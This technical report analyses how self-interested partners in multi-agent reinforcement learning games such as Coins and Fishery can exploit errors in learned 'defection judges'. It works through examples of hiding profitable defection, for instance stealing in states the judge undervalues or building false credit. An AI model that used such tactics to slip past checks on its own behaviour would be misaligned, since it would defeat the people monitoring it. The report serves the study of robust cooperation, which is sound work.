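# Exploiting the learned defection judges of reciprocating agents

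## Reciprocating agents, defection judges and the question of blind spots

A reciprocating agent is a game-playing program that cooperates as long as it judges its partner to be cooperating, and punishes a partner it judges to be defecting. The idea comes from the study of social dilemmas, situations in which each party does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all of them do so. Punishment makes selfishness unprofitable, so even a self-interested partner has a reason to cooperate. In simple games the agent can recognise defection directly from its partner's move. In richer games it needs a defection judge, a component that scores the partner's observed behaviour for cooperation or defection. Since the late 2010s researchers have built such judges from trained neural networks. These networks make mistakes, which raises the question of whether a self-interested partner can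 find behaviour that harms the agent and earns the partner more than cooperation would, but still gets a cooperative score.

### When defection is a labelled move

The standard small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, but if both defect, each gets 2 points less than if both had cooperated.

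In a repeated game, a player can base each move on its partner's last one. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport entered in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 4 points for the defection and 0 in the next round, when tit-for-tat copies it. Steady cooperation would have earned 6 points over those two rounds. A partner that keeps defecting gets 4 points once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 throughout. With these payoffs, either kind of defection beats steady cooperation only if the partner values a point in the next round at less than a third of a point now.

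Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, list reasons to imitate tit-for-tat. It avoids exploitation by defectors, does well with other conditional cooperators, and can return to cooperation after an accidental defection. A partner can also easily understand it and see that cheating is a bad idea.

Tit-for-tat needs no judge, because each move is already labelled as cooperation or defection. But a partner can exploit some reciprocating rules even when the agent reads every move correctly. Tit for two tats, which Runestone Academy includes among the strategies for a classroom tournament, defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers retaliation, and averages 3.5 points a round while the agent averages 1.5.

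### When defection is a course of behaviour

Leibo and colleagues argued that in real dilemmas cooperativeness belongs to whole courses of behaviour and often comes in degrees. They introduced the sequential social dilemma, a game played over many steps in which cooperative and selfish courses of behaviour produce payoffs ordered like those of a classic dilemma. To classify behaviour, they had to choose a measure and set two thresholds on it. In their game Gathering, where two players collect apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam, the measure was how often a player fired the beam. Behaviour below the lower threshold counts as cooperation, behaviour above the upper one counts as defection, and anything in between is neither. A more recent test suite, *SocialJax* (2025), also divides behaviour into separate cooperating and defecting sets.

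The game of Coins shows the difficulty on a small scale. In the version that Lerer and Peysakhovich used, two players move around a 5×5 board. Coins appear one at a time, each in one player's colour, and a player collects a coin by moving onto it. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but if it is in the other player's colour, that player loses 2. The pair does best when each leaves the other's coins alone. If both grab everything and are equally quick, the pair gains 1 point from half the coins and loses 1 point from the other half, so their scores average zero.

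The only moves in Coins are up, down, left and right, so no move is in itself a defection. A step to the left may lead towards the other player's coin, the player's own coin, or neither. Coins is still simple enough that a programmer could write a line of code to flag every stolen coin. This is harder in CleanUp-Lite, where apples grow only if somebody does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) note in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* that the game has no single clearly defined way to defect. A player can zap the other one, or eat apples and leave the river dirty, and either choice may also hurt the player who makes it.

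Tit-for-tat offers little help in such a game. In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) note that it requires a perfect view of what the partner does and a perfect understanding of what each action will lead to. Learned judges instead estimate what each action will lead to.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

A *policy* gives the probability that a player takes each available action in every state of a game. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trial and error, making actions that led to more reward more likely. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained two policies for their agent by having copies of it play each other. They rewarded each copy with the sum of both players' points to train a cooperative policy, and with only its own points to train a defecting one. In Coins, the cooperative policy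 learned to take only matching coins, while the defecting policy learned to take every coin.

A *Q-function* gives the total future reward that a player can expect if it takes a particular action in a particular state and both players then follow given policies. Later rewards usually count for a little less. A judge can use the Q-function to calculate how much the partner stood to gain by departing from cooperation, by subtracting the value of the cooperative action from the value of the action the partner took. In practice, a network learns these values from recorded play, and they can be wrong.

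The agent can also get the same figure from *rollouts*: it copies the current state into a simulator, plays the game on from there many times and averages the rewards. This requires a simulator and a good deal of computing during play, but no learned Q-function. A judge that uses rollouts is still a learned judge, because the trained policies choose the moves inside the simulation.

An *off-path state* is one that the cooperative policies seldom or never reach, so there is little training data on it. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's example, from the game Coins, the cooperative policies never take the partner's coins, so a Q-function learned from cooperative play may be inaccurate about that move. The problem arises in other games too, because a defection is a departure from the cooperative policy, and a judge trained on cooperative play will have the least data on the behaviour it has to recognise.

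The *punishment phase* is a run of turns in which the agent plays its defecting policy before returning to cooperation. Morri and colleagues fix the number of turns in advance, while Lerer and Peysakhovich compute the number so that the partner loses more than it gained. In both designs the phase begins only when an accumulated score passes a threshold, so the agent never punishes a partner whose score stays below it.

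### What the partner wants, knows and can do

*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) describes its threat in terms of the attacker's objective, knowledge and capabilities. The same categories apply here, but the objective is different. The attacker in that paper tries to minimise the victim's reward, whereas a self-interested partner tries to maximise its own, and the agent's losses are a by-product. Training will therefore not favour a trick that hurts the agent but earns the partner nothing.

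The partner sees the play and its own reward. It isn't told that the agent reciprocates, what the agent counts as defection or where the threshold lies, and it cannot inspect the agent's networks. Its main advantage is that it can play as many games as it likes against a frozen agent, meaning one whose networks no longer change. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers under much the same conditions in *Adversarial Policies*. They defend the frozen opponent as realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

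Freezing the agent makes the partner's task easier. A player whose policy never changes is in effect part of the environment, so the two-player game becomes a one-player problem to which ordinary reinforcement learning can be applied. One complication is that a reciprocating agent keeps a running score that the partner cannot see. Stealing a coin from the same position may therefore be safe early in the game but lead to punishment later. A partner with some memory of the game can learn to allow for this, because the agent's moves change when a punishment phase starts, and the partner's reward changes soon afterwards.

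*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent robust to exploitation as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. When the agent relies on a learned judge, that evidence is the judge's output. A partner can learn to exploit the judge without intending to deceive anyone or even having a concept of the judge, because trial and error will favour any behaviour that earns reward without triggering punishment.

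### Rule slack, blind spots and harm at one's own cost

Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game such as driving. So when a reciprocating agent in a social dilemma loses points to a selfish partner, its judge has not necessarily made a mistake.

The loss may come from *rule slack*, which is defection that the agent's rule would tolerate even if its judge made no errors. Tit for two tats has such slack. Designers of learned judges add slack deliberately because the judges' estimates are noisy and punishing an innocent partner hurts both sides. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that a higher threshold tolerates more error in the estimates but "relaxes the incentive constraints" on the partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer include an explicit "slack parameter" for leniency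 and describe tuning their rule as a trade-off between false alarms and missed defectors.

A *blind spot* is a set of situations in which a learned judge scores a profitable defection as cooperative or nearly so. An example from Coins, with invented figures, shows how much this can add to the agent's losses. Suppose each stolen coin earns the thief 1 point and loses the agent 2, and the agent punishes its partner once the judge's running total of the thief's gains exceeds 5. If the judge scores correctly, the partner can steal five coins before the sixth brings punishment, and the agent loses 10 points from those five. Now suppose the judge scores each theft at 0.05 instead of 1. Games in Lerer and Peysakhovich's training lasted 500 steps on average, with a one-in-ten chance of a new coin on each step when the board was empty, so a typical game would have at most about 50 coins, half of them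 in the agent's colour. The partner could steal all 25 without being punished, because the total would reach only 1.25, and the agent would lose 50 points. The designer could calculate the losses the threshold allowed when choosing it, but the blind spot was unintended.

A partner can also harm the agent by sacrificing its own reward. In Coins, a new coin appears only once the board is clear, so a partner can halt the game by refusing to pick up a coin of its own colour. An agent following its cooperative policy will leave that coin alone, and neither player scores. Peysakhovich and Lerer concede that their agent has no general guarantee against partners who set out to destroy value. This is a weakness, but a self-interested partner has no reason to use it, and an example of it does not show that a partner can gain by exploiting the agent.

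One can tell rule slack from a blind spot by replaying the same behaviour with an error-free judge. This means replacing the network's estimates with the true values and leaving the rest of the agent's rule unchanged, including the cooperative policy, the threshold and the length of punishment. If the agent would then have punished the partner, the partner was profiting from a blind spot; otherwise, the profit came from rule slack. This test is the report's own, not an established procedure.

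The replay method has limits. It is valid only up to the first punishment, because the game would have gone differently after that. Many cases will also be mixed. In the invented example, the first five coins come from slack and the other twenty from a blind spot. True values cannot be computed in most games complicated enough to need a network, and a very large batch of rollouts may be the nearest substitute. A partner may also be punished and still come out ahead, in which case the judge detected the defection but the punishment was too light.

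Several kinds of evidence bear on whether partners can find blind spots, and they differ in what they can show. A proof can rule out profitable defection, but only for a judge that meets the proof's assumptions. Matches against a partner with a fixed policy show how the agent copes with that policy. Training a new learner against a frozen agent comes closest to the threat described above, and Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest it as a measure of exploitability, asking whether the learner "can find some way to cheat". If the learner finds one, that settles the question for that agent; if it doesn't, a longer or cleverer search might have. An exploiter built to simulate the judge has more information than a partner learning by trial and error, so its success would prove that an opening exists but not that such a partner would find it. Attacks on networks in zero-sum games can show how readily a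 search finds errors in a frozen player, but those errors are in choosing moves, not in judging a partner. In any of these experiments, the judge's scores must be checked against better ones to tell whether a partner's profit comes from a blind spot or from rule slack.

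## How learned judges score a partner

A learned judge compares the partner's behaviour with a benchmark. Its blind spots depend on the benchmark and on which parts of the comparison use trained networks. Researchers proposed at least six such judges between 2017 and 2026. Some estimate how much the partner gained, and others estimate how much the agent lost. One measures only how closely the partner's play resembles recorded examples of cooperation.

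### What the partner gained

Lerer and Peysakhovich named their agent approximate Markov tit-for-tat, after the Markov games it plays, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the players' actions. At each step its judge calculates a debit, the partner's estimated gain from departing from the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen:

debit = Q(state, partner's action) − Q(state, cooperative action)

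Both Q-values count the partner's own reward and assume that both players follow the cooperative policies from the next step on. The debit therefore covers a single departure from cooperation followed by a return to it.

Suppose in Coins the partner walks two squares to one of the agent's coins and takes it. The first step receives a debit of about zero, because the cooperative policy would still leave the coin alone from there. The second step receives nearly all of the debit, because it immediately earns the partner a point.

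An idealised version of the agent, with exact Q-values, starts a punishment phase after any positive debit. Learned estimates are too inaccurate for that, so the working version adds up the debits and punishes only when the total passes the threshold. Negative debits count too, so a move that loses the partner half a point lowers the total by half a point, and the partner can gain that much more later before the agent reacts.

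If the debits are correct, this does little damage. The total then roughly measures how far the partner is ahead of where steady cooperation would have left it, and the partner cannot get much further ahead than the threshold without being punished. If the debits are wrong, the partner might profit by finding a theft that the judge undervalues. It could also find a harmless move that the judge scores as a sacrifice, and repeat it to build up false credit that would cover thefts the judge scores correctly.

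When the total passes the threshold, the agent works out how many turns of punishment would reduce the partner's payoff by more than α times its debit, where α is a constant greater than 1. With α at 1.5 and a debit of 6, for example, the punishment has to reduce the payoff by more than 9 points. An agent whose judge underestimates the debit therefore tends to punish too lightly as well as too late. The paper's pseudocode is inconsistent, because one line calculates the length of the punishment from the accumulated debit and the next calculates it from the threshold. If the threshold sets the length, a partner that overshoots it with one very large gain gets too short a punishment. In either case, the agent resets the total to zero and doesn't add to it until the punishment is over.

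In their main experiments, Lerer and Peysakhovich calculated debits with rollouts. If the partner's action matches the cooperative policy's choice, the debit is zero. If not, the agent simulates two equal batches of games from the current state. In one batch the simulated partner starts with the action the real partner took, and in the other with the cooperative action. The cooperative policies then play both sides for a fixed number of turns. The debit is the difference between the partner's average total reward in the two batches. A partner that takes a different but equally good route to its own coin gets a debit of zero on average, so the agent keeps cooperating.

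*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) correctly describes this agent's rule for switching between policies as "hand-coded", but the rule's numbers come from the trained policies, which choose both the benchmark action and the simulated moves. If a defection leads to a position that the cooperative policies never encountered in training, they may play it badly, and a gain that a competent partner would have collected may not appear in the simulation. Gains that arrive after the last simulated turn will not appear either, so Lerer and Peysakhovich recommend short rollouts only for games in which an action cannot affect rewards after that turn.

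### Why a learned Q-function is unreliable in off-path states

A trained Q-function would give the debit much faster than rollouts do, but it is hard to make it accurate enough.

For each action in the recorded play, training moves the network's estimate towards the reward that followed plus the estimated value of what came next. Training never directly corrects the estimate for an action that nobody took, so that estimate is a by-product of corrections for other actions in other states.

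Theft in Coins is such an action, because the cooperative policies never steal. The network is trained on many examples in which stepping onto a coin of the player's own colour earns a point. It may extend that pattern to coins of the other colour and so value a theft about correctly. But in the same games a coin of the other colour never earns the player anything, so the network may equally well treat it as an empty square, which would make the debit for a theft close to zero. The training data are consistent with both outcomes, and the network may generalise differently in different parts of the board.

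Lerer and Peysakhovich give two reasons why the estimates have to be so accurate. First, their argument that a partner can't gain by cheating relies on the agent detecting every profitable single departure, so the Q-function has to be accurate for every action in every state, including actions that cooperative players never choose. Second, the judge adds up debits over the whole game, so small errors in the same direction accumulate. If the partner takes an equally good alternative route on 250 of a game's 500 steps, and the network overvalues each alternative by 0.02, the total reaches 5, the threshold in the earlier Coins example, even though the partner has stolen nothing. If the network undervalues each alternative by 0.02, the partner finishes with 5 points of credit, enough to offset five extra thefts. Rollouts also have random errors, but these shrink as the number of simulated copies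 grows.

A low average error gives little protection against exploitation, because a learning partner that finds a state where the judge's error favours it will return there, however rare that state was in the training data. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a learned Q-function to maintain cooperation in Coins, but they had to add training on off-path states.

### What the agent received

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between inferring a partner's cooperativeness from its actions and inferring it from the agent's own rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer built an agent that relies on rewards alone, and called its rule consequentialist conditional cooperation. They designed it for games in which the agent cannot see its partner's actions.

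One example is the game Fishery, in which two players fish from opposite sides of a lake and neither can see the other's side. Fish start out young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so the pair does best if each player lets the young fish swim across to the other. If its partner catches young fish instead, the agent will notice only that fewer mature ones arrive.

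To decide how much reward it should expect, the agent simulates two batches of complete games with its trained policies. In one batch both players cooperate, and in the other a cooperator meets a defector. At each step of the real game it then calculates a threshold:

threshold = (1 − α) × (low total from the cooperative games) + α × (average total against the defector)

The "low total" is a percentile of the totals from simulated cooperative games, set by a parameter q. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's Fishery example, q is 0.1, so a tenth of those games fall below the low total. A low percentile allows for chance, different starting positions, and partners whose cooperative policy differs a little from the agent's own. The example sets α, which controls leniency, to 0.05. This is a different α from the one that sets the length of punishment in approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

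Suppose that by step 500 a tenth of the simulated cooperators have earned less than 400 points, and agents facing a defector have earned 200 on average. The threshold is then 0.95 × 400 + 0.05 × 200, or 390, so an agent would cooperate with 395 points but defect with 385. It keeps defecting until its total reaches the current threshold. A partner can shorten this punishment by making moves that give the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

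This rule allows sizeable losses before it triggers punishment. If the average cooperative game yields 450 points by step 500, an average agent can lose 60 points to a partner by then without punishing it. The total is also cumulative, so a lucky or generous start leaves room for exploitation later. An error-free judge applying the same formula would allow these losses too, so they result from the rule itself rather than from errors in the learned judge.

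Errors in the networks affect the judge through the threshold. If the trained cooperative policy earns less than a good one would, the agent will expect too little from its partner. A simulated defector that is harsher than real ones also lowers the threshold, but only slightly at these settings. If the average against it fell from 200 to 100, the threshold would drop by 5 points. Neither error depends on what the real partner does, because the simulations run without it. The judge compares the threshold with the reward the agent has actually collected, so a partner can't improve its score by steering the game into off-path states, as it might with a learned Q-function. If the agent's policy plays badly in such states, its reward falls, and so does the partner's score.

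The disadvantage of judging outcomes is that luck affects the score, and harm counts only after it has happened. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the role of luck with an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an even split and one that usually doesn't. A judge of outcomes would mark down someone who chose the fair die and had an unlucky roll, but not someone who chose the unfair die and happened to roll an even split. A judge that values actions in advance, like the debit, would score the choice of die.

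### How cooperative the play looks

*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) treats judging a partner as a recognition problem. A network estimates how cooperative the partner is from a sequence of recent game states, given as images. The agent does not see its partner's actions or rewards.

They tested the idea in Gathering and in their own game, Apple-Pear. In Apple-Pear, an apple and a pear lie on the board, and each player gets 1 point for its preferred fruit, 0.5 for the other, and a small penalty for every step. A cooperative player collects only its preferred fruit, while a defecting player collects both whenever the reward exceeds the step penalties.

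To produce training data, Wang and colleagues first trained a cooperative and a defecting baseline policy by varying how much weight each player's training reward gave to the other's points. In Apple-Pear, the cooperative baseline weighted both players' rewards equally, while the defecting one put 0.75 on its own reward and still put 0.25 on the other player's. In Gathering, the cooperative baseline counted the other player's points at half their value, and the defecting one ignored them.

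They then recorded games in which the partner followed one of the two baselines, labelling every sequence of states 1 for the cooperative baseline and 0 for the defecting one. They varied how cooperative the agent's policy was, so that the training data would show the same partner playing against different agent policies. For Gathering they collected 4,000 examples for each of four sequence lengths, from 40 to 70 states. Their pseudocode seems to add partners of intermediate cooperativeness to the training data, but the formula for the data set and the description of the experiments include only the two baselines.

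The network is a recurrent classifier, which processes the images in order and carries a memory from one to the next. It outputs the probability that the partner is following the cooperative baseline. A second branch learns to reconstruct the images, which encourages the shared layers to retain useful detail about the scene. During training, mistakes on defecting sequences count twice as much as mistakes on cooperative ones.

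Wang and colleagues read this probability as a position on a continuous scale. They created intermediate partners by blending the baselines, so a partner of degree 0.7 gives weight 0.7 to the cooperative policy's action probabilities and 0.3 to the defecting policy's. The network's output rose almost linearly with the degree. They fitted a line for each of the agent's own policies and used these lines to convert outputs into degrees. They caution that only the order of the degrees is meaningful, so a partner at 0.6 is not twice as cooperative as one at 0.3.

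The calibration covers only blends of two particular policies. A partner that learns for itself may not resemble any such blend, and the output then shows only which baseline its play looks more like. The network will rely on whatever distinguishes the baselines in the recordings, which may not be the harm itself. Wang and colleagues report that in Gathering the main feature is how often a player fires its beam. If a partner kept the agent away from the apples without firing, the network would have had no training example that taught it to rate that partner as less cooperative. In Apple-Pear the baselines sometimes behave identically, because both collect a preferred fruit that is close by, so a defector may look cooperative for a while.

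The agent blends its own two policies to match the partner's estimated degree of cooperation, plus a small bonus that lets two wary players work up to full cooperation. It has no threshold or punishment phase, so any increase in the estimate makes it a little more generous. To avoid overreacting to one reading, it can be set to move only part of the way towards each new estimate. In Gathering it moved 2% of the way at each step, so if the estimate dropped from 1 to 0 and stayed there, the agent would take about 34 steps to get halfway, ignoring the bonus. In Apple-Pear it adopted each new estimate in full.

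### What the partner did to the agent

Eccles and colleagues went back to estimating value, but this time the agent's value and not the partner's. They trained a selfish learner, the innovator, alongside an agent called the imitator, whose judge is a "niceness network". The niceness of a partner's action is the amount by which it raises or lowers the reward that the agent can expect:

niceness = Q(partner's state, partner's action) − V(partner's state)

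Q is the agent's expected future reward once the partner has chosen its action, and V is the same expectation before the choice. The network learns both during play from the partner's states and actions and the agent's own rewards. It adds up niceness over the game, giving older actions less weight so that the agent can forgive.

The judge compares a partner's choices with the partner's own usual behaviour, because V averages over that behaviour. If the estimates are exact, the niceness of a partner's choices therefore averages zero in every state, however harmful those choices are. This follows from the formula, although Eccles and colleagues do not discuss it. For example, a partner that takes the agent's coin at every opportunity scores zero for doing so, because V already accounts for the theft. The score is still zero when true values replace the estimates, so by that test this is rule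 slack.

The effect is weaker for a partner that steals only some of the time. In Coins, the trained network gave an average niceness of −0.35 to actions that took the agent's coin, although the agent loses 2 points in a theft. In one example, it also gave negative values to steps towards such a coin, which suggests that it had already counted part of the loss before the theft. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the debit falls almost entirely on the theft, because it is calculated on the assumption that the partner will go back to cooperating.

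Eccles and colleagues note that the network's estimates are uninformative for off-path actions, which the partner rarely takes. The agent uses the same network to score its own behaviour, after swapping the coin colours in Coins so that both players' positions look alike, so they penalise the agent in training for choosing actions that would be very unusual for the partner. The penalty does not restrict the partner, whose own play supplies the training data and therefore determines which of its actions the judge has learned to evaluate.

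The niceness score is used in a training reward, which falls in proportion to the square of the difference between the agent's accumulated niceness and its partner's. The agent therefore does best by being about as helpful or harmful as its partner. If the partner's total is −2 and the agent's is 0, the squared difference is 4, and it falls to 0 if the agent's total also reaches −2. Over many games, the agent's policy learns to match its partner in this way within a single game. The niceness network has no role in choosing moves, so a partner facing a frozen copy of the agent would be playing only against the policy that the network helped to train.

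Eccles and colleagues also built a version with a hand-written measure of niceness. In Coins it subtracts a point for each stolen coin, and in Cleanup, which poses the same dilemma as CleanUp-Lite, it adds a point for each piece of waste removed from the river. This score is calculated without a network, although a network still chooses the agent's moves. A programmer has to decide in advance what counts as helpful.

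*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) uses a similar score in agents called Reciprocators. The score, "value influence", is the agent's expected reward given everyone's actions, minus its expected reward when the partner's action is averaged over the partner's usual behaviour. One network estimates the first value using all the actions as input. Another learns to predict the same value without the partner's action, and its prediction is subtracted from the first network's estimate. The method assumes that the agent can observe the full state of the game and both players' actions and rewards.

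If that benchmark closely tracked the partner's behaviour, the score would average zero for a consistently harmful partner, as it does with niceness. Zhou and colleagues deliberately make it lag by training it on several past episodes and updating it only periodically, so a partner that suddenly turns harmful scores badly against its own earlier record. They warn that frequent updates on recent play would let an adversary manipulate the benchmark. The delay makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, because a partner could become harmful gradually enough for the benchmark to keep up.

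The Reciprocator keeps an "influence balance", which Zhou and colleagues adapted from Lerer and Peysakhovich's running total of debits. At each step the balance changes by the partner's influence on the agent minus the agent's influence on the partner. If a theft lowers the agent's expected reward by 2 points, the balance falls from 0 to −2. If the agent's next action lowers the partner's expected reward by 1 point, and the partner does nothing that affects the agent, the balance rises to −1. Subtracting the agent's own influence lets the balance return to zero once the agent has reciprocated. It also adds a source of error, because an agent that overestimates the harm it has done in return will stop retaliating too early.

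As with niceness, the balance sets an extra training reward rather than starting a punishment phase. This reward is the existing balance multiplied by the agent's influence on the partner. With a balance of −2, an action that leaves the partner 1 point worse off earns the agent 2 extra points, and one that leaves the partner 1 point better off reduces the agent's reward by 2. The agent learns its policy from this reward and its ordinary reward together.

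The most recent design, Morri and colleagues' Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, returns to a threshold and a punishment phase, but without access to the partner's rewards. At each step it estimates how much worse off the agent is than it would be with a cooperative partner:

loss = (average value to the agent if the partner acted like the agent's own cooperative policy) − (value to the agent given the partner's actual action)

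The agent adds each loss to a running total that cannot fall below zero. When the total passes the threshold, the agent resets it to zero and begins a punishment phase of fixed length. As in approximate Markov tit-for-tat, it keeps no score while punishing.

The floor at zero prevents a partner from saving up credit. Suppose a partner's actions have estimated losses of −1, −1, +1 and +1, where a negative loss means that the action helped the agent. A plain sum would end at 0, but the floored total stays at 0 for the first two actions and ends at 2. The floor does not protect the agent when apparent help follows harm. If losses alternate between +1 and −1, the total never exceeds 1, so a partner could still benefit from a harmless move that the judge mistakes for help by making it between thefts.

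The agent doesn't know how a cooperative partner would behave, so it uses its own cooperative policy as the benchmark. Morri and colleagues base this on the idea of taking the other player's perspective. This works naturally in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players have the same two moves and no position on a board. In a grid game, the right move depends on where a player is standing, but the published formula applies the agent's policy to the current state without swapping the two players' positions. Unless the code swaps them, the benchmark may consist of moves that suit the agent's position rather than the partner's. CleanUp-Lite presents a similar difficulty because good cooperation may require one player to clean while the other picks apples.

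The agent also takes its partner's perspective when learning to cooperate. It adds the ordinary value of an action to the value its own Q-function would give if the players' actions were swapped. This second value is a rough estimate of the partner's welfare. To calculate it, the agent must predict how the partner will respond to each action. A set of networks learns to do this from recorded play by summarising the partner's recent behaviour and predicting its next move.

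That response model has no direct effect on the score. The added value depends on the state, the agent's action and the predicted response, not on what the partner actually did, so it appears in both halves of the loss formula and cancels out. This follows from Morri and colleagues' equations, though they do not point it out. The response model affects the judge only through the cooperative policy it helped to train, so a deceptive partner would not improve its score against a frozen agent by causing the model to predict wrongly during play.

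The Q-function is more vulnerable. For the frozen version of the agent, Morri and colleagues trained the cooperative policy and its Q-function by having cooperative copies play each other. As in Coins, these games are likely to contain few of the defections that the Q-function must later evaluate, although the training method encourages some randomness in the agent's actions, which should supply a few examples. In another version, the agent learns while playing the partner it is judging, so the partner's behaviour influences the Q-function as well as the score.

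### Gains, losses and learned parts

In Coins it makes little difference whether a judge measures the partner's gain or the agent's loss, because every theft produces both in the same proportion. In other games, a partner can gain without hurting the agent, for example by collecting something the agent would never have reached. A partner can also hurt the agent by destroying something, even when this lowers its own payoff, and approximate Markov tit-for-tat would count that sacrifice in the partner's favor.

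In the exploitation discussed here, the partner profits and the agent is harmed, but the partner only has to hide whichever of these the judge measures. It is enough for a judge of gains to underestimate the profit, or for a judge of losses to underestimate the harm. The table lists what each judge measures and which of its parts are learned.

| Judge | What it observes | Training data | What the score measures | How the agent responds | Learned parts |
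|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | State and partner's action | Self-play, once with shared and once with selfish rewards | Partner's gain compared with the cooperative action | Punishes when the signed total passes a threshold, for longer if the debit is larger | Cooperative and defecting policies; also the Q-function if it replaces rollouts |
| Consequentialist conditional cooperation | Agent's own reward | Self-play, once with shared and once with selfish rewards | Agent's total reward compared with simulated games | Defects while the total is below the threshold | Cooperative and defecting policies, including those that simulate the threshold |
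| Cooperation-degree network | Sequence of game images | Games in which the partner follows one of two baseline policies | Resemblance to the cooperative baseline | Adjusts its own cooperativeness gradually, with no threshold | Classifier and both baseline policies |
| Niceness network | Partner's states and actions | Partner's play and agent's rewards, collected while both learn | Agent's gain or loss compared with the partner's usual behaviour | Learns from a reward for matching the partner's niceness | Both value estimates and the agent's policy |
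| Reciprocators | State, and both players' actions and rewards | Several recent episodes of play with the partner | Agent's gain or loss compared with the partner's usual behaviour, less what the agent has returned | Learns from a reward for returning help or harm | Value estimates, benchmarks and the agent's policy |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | State and both players' actions | Self-play, or play with the partner | Agent's loss compared with a partner that acts like the agent | Punishes for a fixed time when a total floored at zero passes a threshold | Q-function, both policies and the response model |

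## What the proofs guarantee when the judge is learned

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that even an all-knowing partner does best to cooperate with approximate Markov tit-for-tat. For consequentialist conditional cooperation, they proved a weaker result about long-run averages. Both proofs assume that the agent has exact policies and values, but a real agent has to learn them. The theorems therefore don't cover an agent with a learned judge, and how much such an agent can lose depends on how a partner can exploit the judge's errors.

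### The theorem for approximate Markov tit-for-tat

The theorem covers the idealised agent, which punishes any positive debit. Let d* be the most that the partner can gain, anywhere in the game, from a single departure from the cooperative policy. Let δ be the discount factor, the value now of a point received at the next step. Lerer and Peysakhovich require the partner to have enough to lose from punishment in every state:

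partner's value under mutual cooperation − partner's value under mutual defection > d*/δ

The proofs also assume that any two cooperative policies work equally well together, so the players never fail because they cooperate in different ways. A partner facing punishment is assumed to do no better than play the defecting policy too, however long the punishment lasts. Under these conditions, a "fully omniscient" partner earns most by cooperating while the agent cooperates and defecting while the agent punishes. Because the agent starts by cooperating, the two cooperate forever.

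The proof treats the agent as part of the partner's environment. The partner then faces a one-player problem whose state consists of the position in the game and the number of punishment turns left. If any plan beats the proposed one, then so does a plan that changes a single action and afterwards returns to the proposal. This is because the last departure in a longer course of cheating either raises the partner's return by itself or can be dropped without lowering that return, in which case the same argument applies to the departure before it. Considering plans with a last departure is enough because discounting makes departures in the distant future matter very little.

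That leaves two cases to check. During punishment, no single change helps the partner, because the defecting policy is by assumption its best reply. During cooperation, a single departure gains the partner at most d*. Because rewards are bounded, a long enough punishment lowers the partner's return by almost as much as permanent defection would, and some finite length must lower it by more than d*/δ. The punishment starts one step after the departure, so this loss is discounted by δ, but it still exceeds d* and therefore outweighs the gain.

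The one-step delay also means that α, the multiple of the debit that the punishment has to exceed, should strictly be at least 1/δ, or about 1.02 at the discount factor of 0.98 that Lerer and Peysakhovich used to train their Coins agents. (Their printed inequality for the length of punishment also has its two terms the wrong way round, apparently a slip.)

The theorem guarantees that cheating doesn't benefit the partner, even if the partner knows the rule, the agent's policies and everything about the game. But the proof assumes that the judge never gives a profitable theft a debit of zero.

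### What an error in the debit costs

The threshold makes a learned judge workable, but the theorem does not cover an agent that uses it, even when the debits are exact. This is because a partner that stops just short of the threshold keeps what it has gained.

The following example is the report's own, with invented figures and no discounting. For each stolen coin, the partner gains 1 point and the agent loses 2. The agent punishes when the total debit exceeds a threshold of 2, and the punishment makes the partner lose twice the total debit.

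With an accurate judge, the third theft brings the total to 3. The partner has gained 3 points and now loses 6. It would do better to steal two coins and stop, in which case it gains 2 points and the agent loses 4, all of it rule slack.

Now suppose the judge scores thefts in one region of the board at 0.1 each. Twenty thefts there bring the total to exactly 2, and only the twenty-first triggers punishment. By then the partner has gained 21 points and the agent has lost 42. The partner then loses about 4.2 points to the punishment, because the agent bases it on the same faulty total, so the partner ends up about 16.8 points ahead. The table shows how the outcome changes with the size of the error. The agent's losses exclude anything it gives up while punishing.

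| Judge's score for each theft | Theft that triggers punishment | Partner's gain by then | Cost of punishment to partner | Partner's net gain | Agent's loss from thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3rd | 3 | 6 | −3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5th | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 9th | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 21st | 21 | 4.2 | 16.8 | 42 |

Punishment outweighs the partner's true gain only if the judge measures more than 1/α of that gain. With α at 2, a judge that scores thefts at 0.6 of their true gain punishes late but still makes them unprofitable. At 0.4, the partner profits even after being punished. The designer could raise α, but then every false alarm would lead to a larger punishment.

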